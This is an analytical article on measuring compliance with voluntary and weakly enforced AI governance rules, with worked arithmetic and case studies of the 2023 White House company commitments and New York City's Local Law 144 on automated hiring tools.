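# How often soft-law AI governance rules are actually followed

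## What soft law is and what counts as following it

Soft law means rules that set expectations but carry no legal penalty for breaking them. It includes company pledges, codes of conduct, professional guidelines, technical standards and statements of principle. Governments, companies and international bodies have written hundreds of such rules for artificial intelligence, most of them since 2016, and many countries had them years before they had any statute on the subject. Examples include the AI Principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, and a company's promise to test its next model before selling it.

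How often organisations follow soft-law rules is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because "compliance" has several meanings and much of the evidence is inside organisations that never promised to release it.

The usual definition of soft law comes from *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, which describes instruments that set "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". No official can fine a company simply for breaking a voluntary pledge, but doing so may still have consequences. In Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), a recorded interview, Marchant pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving its customers if it says it will follow a voluntary programme and then does not. Insurers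 can also refuse cover.

### From pledge to statute

Soft-law rules differ in how binding they are. The weakest are voluntary pledges, such as the commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in 2023. Directives that bind only government departments are somewhat firmer. Canada's, for example, requires federal departments to assess the risks of an automated decision system before they use it. New York City's law on hiring algorithms applies to private firms and carries fines, but it is weakly enforced, meaning that it is formally binding but compliance is seldom inspected and violations are seldom penalised. A pledge can also become law. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are documents stating how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. California has since required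 large developers to publish these frameworks.

An unenforced statute is not strictly soft law, but it belongs in the same inquiry because an organisation that ignores it, like one that ignores a pledge, will probably face no consequences.

A document's legal form does not settle how much force it has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines five guidance documents for the financial sector. None creates a statutory duty, yet the paper classes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable soft law. All 15 are in the four documents that supervisors issued; the fifth is an advisory committee's report. The paper also identifies 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, some of them in binding law, and 19 specify no consequence for failing to report.

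Specialists sometimes disagree about a text's legal effect. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it falls under a binding statute, the AI Act. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, hold that following the code can earn a company a presumption of compliance with the Act. Schwab and colleagues read the Act more narrowly. In their reading, a company may rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but the legal presumption applies only to formal European standards, and none yet existed for these models in July 2026.

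### Why governments use it, and what people expected

Soft law's main attraction is speed. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher, use the term "pacing problem" to describe technology moving faster than legislatures. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that a statute needs enough legislators to agree, an executive willing to sign and some accommodation among the interests at stake. Almost any body can issue a guideline and amend it later. Marchant recalled a closed meeting on nanotechnology where one US federal agency after another said it would have to rely on soft law for about a decade, because a regulation first needs settled definitions and methods of measurement. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he noted that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. Soft law also crosses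 borders easily and can supply wording for later statutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, for example, that the AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

Supporters expected incentives to secure compliance in place of penalties. A company might follow a code to protect its reputation or avoid a stricter law. Leading journals require scientists publishing stem-cell research to show that they followed the field's guidelines, without any government having ordered it. Marchant was still modest about the approach, suggesting that soft law might be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others".

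*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out critics' two main objections to soft law, that pledges give companies cover to carry on as before and that they delay binding law. A third objection, made in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that the leading AI laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks those commitments address, choose the tests and revise the text when they like. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on options for the Council of Europe, says that self-regulation can complement a state's duty to protect rights but should not replace it.

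### The survey of 634 programmes

The best-known attempt to count these rules is Gutierrez and Marchant's 2021 survey, which covers 634 programmes. According to *Soft law 2.0*, their own summary, a programme qualified if it met the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI, and appeared by 31 December 2019. The survey is now out of date, since that cut-off falls almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. Gutierrez and Marchant also worked mainly in English, using Google Translate for the foreign texts they found, so they probably missed many programmes published in other languages.

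Most of the 634 programmes they collected gave advice. Recommendations and strategies made up 344 of them and statements of principle another 158, while 60 were standards and only 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, an article by the same pair, adds that about 90 per cent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019 and that the public sector had created 36 per cent of them, so soft law was not just companies regulating themselves.

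The most quoted figure comes from Gutierrez and Marchant, who found a publicly disclosed mechanism for implementation or enforcement in 31 per cent of programmes, or roughly 200. This may be too low because, as Gutierrez said at the time, some programmes may have had mechanisms they did not disclose. But Gutierrez and Marchant counted staff training, a budget or an in-house "champion" as mechanisms, as well as checks by an independent third party, so the share with anything an outsider would call enforcement must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

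Having an enforcement mechanism does not show that anyone complied, and the survey contains no data on whether anyone did what the 634 programmes called for. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* uses the enforcement figure to suggest that some 70 per cent of programmes lack the conditions under which voluntary schemes work, but a count of public mentions cannot support that conclusion. The post's concession that the effect of AI soft law on companies' behaviour remains unknown is better supported.

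Later counts measure different things. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a 2024 dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies. The older survey included 60, though broader inclusion rules may explain part of the increase. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers over 1,000 documents, including both laws and soft law. Most come from the US federal government, and a language model classified them, as the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns. The closest successor to the older survey is the study by Schwab and colleagues, who read 101 instruments in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, up to 30 July 2026. They found 382 relevant provisions, only 22 per cent of them in binding law. They left out voluntary company pledges and state that they recorded what the texts require, not what happens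 in practice. Together, these counts give a fair picture of how many rules exist but very little information about how many people follow them.

### Five things "compliance" can mean

Part of the trouble is the word. A company, a minister and a critic can all talk about compliance with one pledge and mean different things by it. Five questions keep the meanings apart:

1. Did the organisation sign?
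2. Did it publish what it said it would publish?
3. Did it act as the rule requires?
4. Did it act well enough to serve the rule's purpose?
5. Is the promise still in force?

Signing is the easiest step to check but the weakest evidence that a rule is being followed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company may claim to take part but change nothing, carry out only some of the measures, or carry them out in a way that outsiders can't verify. Follow-through means doing what the rule says, not only signing it or issuing a document about it.

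One company can publish a good policy on safety testing and skip the tests, while another runs the tests and keeps the results private. The second company has failed to disclose, but it has broken its commitment only if it promised to disclose. Outsiders often cannot tell the two companies apart, so many researchers use a public-evidence test, under which a duty counts as met only if published material shows that it was. This is a sensible working rule, but it counts every silence as a failure, even though a company may have a good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its models against theft.

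Watermarks show why a check on whether a company has taken an action should also assess how well it was done. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated material that lets software recognise the material later, and several companies use them. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested four watermarking systems from Google and Meta in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. For text and audio, the detectors recognised 9 of 10 unaltered samples but only 1 of 20 after everyday changes such as paraphrasing or a different playback speed. For images and video, they still recognised 19 of 20 altered samples. A checklist with the entry "uses a watermark" would rate all four systems the same. The trial was small, with five originals per medium, and used stand-in models where the researchers could not test the commercial product.

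Companies can also withdraw their promises. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that the AI company Anthropic removed a commitment about deleting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from its safety framework. After such a change, the company may comply fully with the current text while doing less than it once promised. Governments withdraw rules too. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's executive order on AI, which was addressed to federal agencies, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' pledges to the White House remained in place.

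None of the five questions is about results. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whom *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* cites, distinguishes between a regulator's activities, the behaviour of those it regulates, and changes in the underlying problem. Even if every company kept a pledge exactly, the harm it was meant to prevent might continue because the companies had pledged to do the wrong thing.

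### Working out a compliance rate

Once it is clear which question is at stake, the arithmetic is short. A compliance rate is the number of duties shown to be met, divided by the number of duties that apply:

compliance rate = M ÷ N

Here M is the number of duties with good evidence of fulfilment, and N is the number of duties that apply. Mistakes in N, the denominator, can distort the result more than mistakes in M. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scores 21 governance instruments against eight areas of risk and finds substantive provisions backed by enforcement in 2 per cent of the combinations. But in 58 per cent of the combinations, the instrument does not address the risk at all. Excluding these combinations raises the share to about 5 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the lower one measures coverage across all the instruments and risks, while the higher one measures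 how often an instrument that addresses a risk has substantive provisions backed by enforcement.

The other difficulty is missing evidence. Let F be the duties with good evidence of a breach and U the duties on which nobody outside can tell, so that N = M + F + U. Counting every unknown as a failure gives the lower bound, and counting every unknown as a success gives the upper bound:

lower bound = M ÷ N

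upper bound = (M + U) ÷ N

The distance between the two is U ÷ N, the share of duties on which the public is in the dark.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry invites 25 companies to pledge that outside experts will test each company's chatbot before its next release, and 20 sign. Over the following year, four of the 20 release nothing, so the pledge applies to 16. Of those 16, eight publish reports showing the test took place, two admit they skipped it, and six say nothing.

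| What someone might report | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed, out of those invited | 20 ÷ 25 | 80% |
| Lower bound | 8 ÷ 16 | 50% |
| Upper bound | (8 + 6) ÷ 16 | 87.5% |
| Companies that tested, out of those with evidence either way | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |

The ministry can report 80 per cent compliance by counting only signatures. An industry association can reach the same figure by excluding the six silent companies, but this is fair only if those six acted at the same rate as the ten that reported. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since a company with a good record usually benefits from showing it, but this doesn't establish what the six did. The share of companies that acted therefore lies between 50 per cent, if none of the six did, and 87.5 per cent, if all of them did, with no particular reason to favour the midpoint.

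The result depends on which question is asked. If an expert read the eight reports and judged three of the tests too limited to reveal anything, the share of companies acting well would be between 5 ÷ 16, or 31 per cent, and 11 ÷ 16, or 69 per cent. If the pledge had also required every company to publish a statement saying whether it had tested, the six silent companies would certainly have broken that requirement, but it would still be unknown whether they had tested.

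The bounds account only for missing evidence. If one of the eight reports is false, the true rate could be below the lower bound, and reports on company pledges usually come from the companies themselves.

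## Turning a vague pledge into tests: the 2023 White House commitments

Most real pledges are less specific than the ministry's imaginary one, which asked for a test by outside experts. In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House about the safety and security of their generative models and the public's trust in them. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text they agreed to, is about three pages long and relies on phrases such as "invest in", "prioritize" and "work toward", which a company could satisfy by doing almost anything. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied. The advocacy group EPIC,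 in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, noted that the announcement included no way to hold them to account.

Where the commitments mention particular models, their scope is also narrow. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under either version, a company could release several smaller models without these commitments applying to any of them.

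### From eight promises to 30 yes-or-no tests

Wang and colleagues assessed how far the 16 companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024. The third commitment illustrates their method. In it, companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for their unreleased model weights. "Invest" is too vague to score, but the paragraph beneath the headline has three more definite parts: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff whose jobs require it.

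Wang and colleagues made each part a separate indicator, worded as closely as possible to the original, and wrote a criterion for what evidence would satisfy it. The access indicator requires a company to restrict access to the weights specifically. Inflection had published a statement that it restricts access to data and code, which are different assets, so it scored 0.

Treating all eight commitments this way produced 30 indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. Each of the 16 companies scored 1 on an indicator if its own published material showed that it had met it, and 0 otherwise, which made 480 scores in total. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards (the reports that developers publish with a model), then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. The cutoff was 31 December 2024. For indicators about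 a specific model, they used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Microsoft's Phi-4. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they reasoned that companies could then control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

This strict form of the public-evidence test makes a loose promise checkable only by adding to it, and sometimes the addition makes the promise harder to keep. The companies agreed to report "the safety evaluations conducted" on new models, but the criterion requires evaluations of severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety results for their flagship models, but Wang and colleagues gave all three a 0 because the results did not cover such weapons. A company that never ran those tests may have broken the separate promise to test for those dangers, but it has not broken the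 promise to report the tests it ran.

The fourth commitment has a similar problem. Companies agree to set up bounties or prizes for people who find flaws in their systems, *or* to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues score these alternatives as two separate indicators, so a company that did exactly what it promised can get half marks. The average score for this commitment is 34.4 per cent. Half of the 16 companies met at least one alternative, so the rate is 50 per cent on the ordinary meaning of "or".

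### How often the two scorers agreed

Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs independently and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, which the paper calls "substantial agreement". All four authors settled the remaining 117 by discussion.

On a yes-or-no question, though, two people will often agree by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

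kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each scorer awarded a point about 53 per cent of the time, the rate in the final scores, they would agree by chance on about 50 per cent of pairs (0.53² + 0.47²). Kappa would then be (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, which is moderate agreement by the usual convention. This estimate is rough, because the two scorers may have awarded points at different rates. It may also understate the reliability of the final scores, since the team clarified its criteria as disagreements arose. Still, differences of a point or two between companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, mean very little.

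Some scores were still uneven after the discussion. Cohere reported that it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to authorised staff, but got no point because infrastructure is not the same as model weights. Google got the point for a document about how it protects its production services in general. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned a point for outside testing by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge of 2023. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) IBM and Inflection had hired outside experts to attack their models, which sounds closer to the promise, but they scored 0 because they had not described the work in enough detail.

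### The scores

Each company's score is its number of points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 25 (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. IBM scored 53.3 per cent and most of the rest between 35 and 50. Apple came last with four points (13.3 per cent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

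The spread across commitments is just as wide. The points below follow from the paper's scores for each pair.

| Commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-made audio and images | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
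| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| All | 30 | 256 of 480 | 53% |

Public reporting deserves the closest look because in this commitment the companies promised to publish information. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to market them, and 15 listed prohibited uses. Only five reported safety evaluations that met the criterion, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Google and Meta described their adversarial testing methods but did not disclose the results.

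All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards simply by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Four versions of the average

Wang and colleagues' study gives several figures for the average score. It is 52 per cent in the abstract on the journal page, 53 per cent in the preprint's abstract, and 54 per cent in the abstract of the published conference paper. The results section of the published paper gives 53.3 per cent, but the company scores listed just below that figure average 52.5 per cent.

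The table of individual scores resolves most of the discrepancy. It contains 256 of 480 possible points, or 53.3 per cent, so that is the figure to use. The company list adds up to 252 because it gives Palantir three fewer points and Scale AI one fewer. The Scale AI point is for sharing information with other companies, which the summary table credits but the detailed notes do not.

Palantir's three points also explain a larger discrepancy, between the 17 per cent average for model-weight security in the abstract and the 22.9 per cent in the results section. At some stage Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not build frontier models and had no such weights to protect. This raised the total from 8 of 48, or 16.7 per cent, to 11 of 48, or 22.9 per cent. The results section still says that eleven companies scored zero and none got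 full marks, which was true only before Palantir received the points. If the duty does not apply to Palantir, it would be better to leave the company out of both the total and the denominator, which gives 8 of 45, or about 18 per cent.

Default points matter much more for watermarking. Eight of the 16 companies had flagship products that made no audio or images, and each received all four points for marking them. Amazon received one point for audio that its model could not produce. Wang and colleagues disclose this and report an average of 83.9 per cent for the companies to which the commitment applied, but they do not correct the overall score. Removing those 33 points and Palantir's three from both the points awarded and the points available leaves 220 of 444, or 49.5 per cent.

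The overall change is small, but it can be large for a single company. Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, scored 11 of 30.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 11 ÷ 30 | 37% |
| Remove four points for marking audio and images it did not make | 7 ÷ 26 | 27% |
| Count the two kinds of bounty as one duty, since either was enough | 7 ÷ 25 | 28% |
| Upper bound: add the 14 duties on which the evidence is missing or inconclusive | 21 ÷ 25 | 84% |

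The upper bound is below 100 per cent because four of Inflection's zeros concern things it had promised to publish, such as safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Unless the search missed a document, those are failures. The other 14 zeros cover matters such as weight security and privacy, on which Inflection had published nothing or too little to satisfy the scorers. So the company may have kept anywhere from just over a quarter to more than four-fifths of its commitments. A ranking that gives only the published score of 37 per cent doesn't show how wide this range is, or that the score is near the bottom of it.

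### Silence, contradiction and what would have happened anyway

Wang and colleagues defend the public-evidence test by arguing that the commitments were public and the companies had advocated transparency. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but companies have reason to keep security practices private, so their silence is weak evidence about their security. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure must be possible, but only Anthropic met the insider-threat indicator.

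They also treat public reporting as the only commitment that requires companies to publish anything, which is slightly too generous to the companies. Under the first commitment, signatories also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, so a company that said nothing about its red-teaming broke that promise.

The points awarded can mislead too. When a company's conduct both helped and hurt, Wang and colleagues credited the helpful part. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Press reports did not count, so companies could not lose points for anything journalists uncovered. The 2024 Transformer news article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeats a Washington Post report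 that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week.

Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed anything. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would be red-teaming their models before release anyway. Two of Meta's points, for a climate partnership and an AI course, rest on announcements from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a document from 2019, so the 2023 pledge cannot have prompted that work. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed, and Wang and colleagues have neither. They recommend that future signatories report what they did differently because of their pledge.

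### Other ways of checking

Melissa Heikkilä had tried a simpler method for MIT Technology Review in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the pledge. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. Her findings mostly match the later scores, with progress on red-teaming and watermarks, and less on public reporting and on rewards for outsiders who find flaws. According to the Benton Institute's summary of her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

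The two checks differ on security. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Heikkilä's article found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, the area in which Wang and colleagues recorded their lowest scores. Their methods probably explain much of this difference. Heikkilä questioned only the first seven companies, while Wang and colleagues read what all 16 had published. The gap is some evidence that companies do security work they don't publish, but it may equally show that they describe their work favorably to reporters.

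Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He said that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded serious problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that OpenAI's bounty excluded flaws in its models altogether. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, partly because it had expanded the programme to cover model issues. Both accounts can be right only if the programme changed in the second half of 2024, but the document Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023. Checking the programme's terms would be more reliable than relying on either account.

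Both checks found that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta told Transformer that it assessed its models' autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues modelled their method, avoids part of the difficulty by measuring only disclosure. Two of the White House study's four authors, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also work on the Index. Each year it scores developers on 100 indicators, which cover how they built a model (including the data and computing power they used), what the model can do, what risks it carries, and how people use it. A company that keeps its training data secret correctly scores zero on the indicators for that data, whatever it does in private. The White House study instead uses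 disclosure as evidence of conduct. The Index is therefore a firmer measure of openness, but it does not show whether companies kept their promises. A company could honour all eight commitments and still score badly on the Index, since the commitments do not require anyone to describe training data.

### After the change of administration

The pledges had no expiry date. In the White House text, the companies "intend" them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force, and a change of president does not meet that condition. The text leaves open whether a state law, or a law covering only some of the eight commitments, would meet it, and who would decide.

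After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated they would. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the government, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop's article contains no answer from the other seven. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the commitments cover. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, expected companies to face less pressure to describe what they were doing.

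Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic removed several of the 2023 commitments from its transparency website. Wang and colleagues had earlier singled out Anthropic's page as a model for the industry because it matched every commitment to the company's actions. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed the deletions, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* lists the pledges to share information on managing risks and to research bias among them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

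The current version of the page, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, still describes red-teaming, bug bounties, information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum and research on discrimination. Anthropic names the pledges that each group of activities serves, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and a later White House pledge on sexual abuse imagery, but does not link any of the activities to the 2023 commitments. Much of the promised work therefore seems to continue at Anthropic under other pledges, and an outsider who wanted to score it against the original promise would have to start from the archived Biden White House website.

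## Finding out who is bound: New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The White House published the names of all 16 companies that made its commitments, so anyone scoring compliance knew which companies to check. A law usually applies to whoever does a certain thing, and there may be no list of those people. If 18 employers comply with a law, that is an excellent result if the law covers 20 and a very poor one if it covers 2,000. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, shows how hard it can be to find out how many employers a law covers.

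The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What the law requires

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell every candidate who lives in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

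The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it passes 40 per cent of male and 30 per cent of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. An employer with a very low ratio can comply in full by publishing it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

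The fines are small for a large company. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets them at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year at the top rate would cost $547,500. Wright and colleagues give that maximum and point out that a federal discrimination case could cost much more.

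### Who decides whether a tool is in scope

The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city treats a tool as meeting this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

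Suppose two firms buy the same program for ranking CVs. The first gives the ranking 60 per cent of the weight in deciding whom to interview, so the law applies. The second gives it 40 per cent and a manager's assessment 60 per cent, so the law does not apply, even though the program may be equally biased in both firms. Neither applicants nor researchers can see these weights.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and one that decides it is out of scope can simply publish nothing. Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone to challenge that decision, and the city keeps no central register of audits.

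### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which produced two more audit reports. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers, and only 11 employers had published both.

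Of the 391 employers, 124 were not advertising a job in New York at the time, so they had no reason to publish anything. Leaving them out changes the results little. Of the 267 that were advertising there, 14 (5.2 per cent) had published an audit and 12 (4.5 per cent) had published a notice.

The sample probably makes publication look more common than it was. Most of the employers were included because they had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top providers of internships, but Wright and colleagues also added employers from a pilot search for published audits, which had found 14 with audits within a month of the law taking effect. They then drew the final 391 employers at random from a list of 511. If all 14 were on that list, about 11 would be expected in the final sample, and those could account for more than half of the 18 reports.

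The count of notices may be too low. The city lets employers send the notice by email or post, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only after someone applied.

### Null compliance

The search found no audit for the other 373 employers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot treat the missing document as a breach without knowing whether the law applies. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, which is itself still either complying or not.

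They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column below applies the law's text to each.

| Reason for finding nothing | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
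| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It has an audit and notifies applicants by email or post | Not for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

At least some of the employers that have published no audit are probably breaking the law. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. A poor result could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawyer might reasonably advise that a city fine is the smaller risk. The published audits fit this account, since only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while auditors in the interviews said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level.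 Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios in two demographic categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

None of this shows how often employers withhold results. Employers with good results may be more eager to publish them, and some that published nothing may never have used a covered tool.

### One count, many compliance rates

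The bounds worked out earlier for missing evidence assume that the number of applicable duties is known. Here it is not. If *s* is the share of the 391 employers that the law covers, and all 18 that published an audit are among them, then:

compliance rate = 18 ÷ (391 × *s*)

| Share of employers in scope | Employers in scope | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 391 | 4.6% |
| Half | about 196 | 9% |
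| One in ten | about 39 | 46% |
| Only the 18 that published | 18 | 100% |

The 18 reports are therefore consistent with almost total disregard for the law and with perfect compliance with the duty to publish. They don't support a headline saying that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, or a claim that most obeyed it.

The employers' replies to the researchers' emails give only an unreliable estimate of *s*. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If the same proportion held for all 391 employers, about 45 would be in scope and the compliance rate would be 40 per cent. But only a small minority replied, and their answers depend on their own judgement of whether the law applies, which is what needs checking. Any employer that wrongly believed itself exempt would shrink the denominator and make the compliance rate look higher than it is.

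The numerator may also include employers that the law does not cover. One employer published an audit but said in a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, its tool was not covered. Companies may do this out of caution or to look responsible. If four of the 18 were not covered and published voluntarily, the rate in the one-in-ten case would drop from 46 to 36 per cent.

A better-designed law could remove much of the uncertainty. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it carries, and collecting the audits in one public place. The law could also require employers that use such software to declare when they consider themselves exempt, which would give inspectors a list to check. Connecticut's new law still requires a judgement about how much a tool influences the decision. It takes effect in October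 2027 and applies where the tool's output is a "substantial factor", according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### What the state's auditors found

As a city agency, DCWP can ask questions that a student searching the web cannot. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, judged DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective, according to DLA Piper.

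The department mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received two about these tools during the period. The auditors made test complaints by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

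Even a working helpline would probably have brought in few cases. In its guidance, DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant usually learns about the tool from the employer's notice. If the employer breaks the law by sending no notice, the applicant may never know there is anything to report. Two complaints in two years are therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

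The department carried out one review without waiting for complaints, in which it examined 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper says the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to give technical advice.

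The 17 are potential violations of particular requirements, and one company may have several, so 17 ÷ 32, or 53 per cent, is not a violation rate. The 32 companies were also an unusual group. Timko and Schmidt explain that they came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies that had already published bias audits. An employer that ignored the law completely could not have been among them. The review therefore provides some evidence about the quality of published audits, but none about how many employers should have published one.

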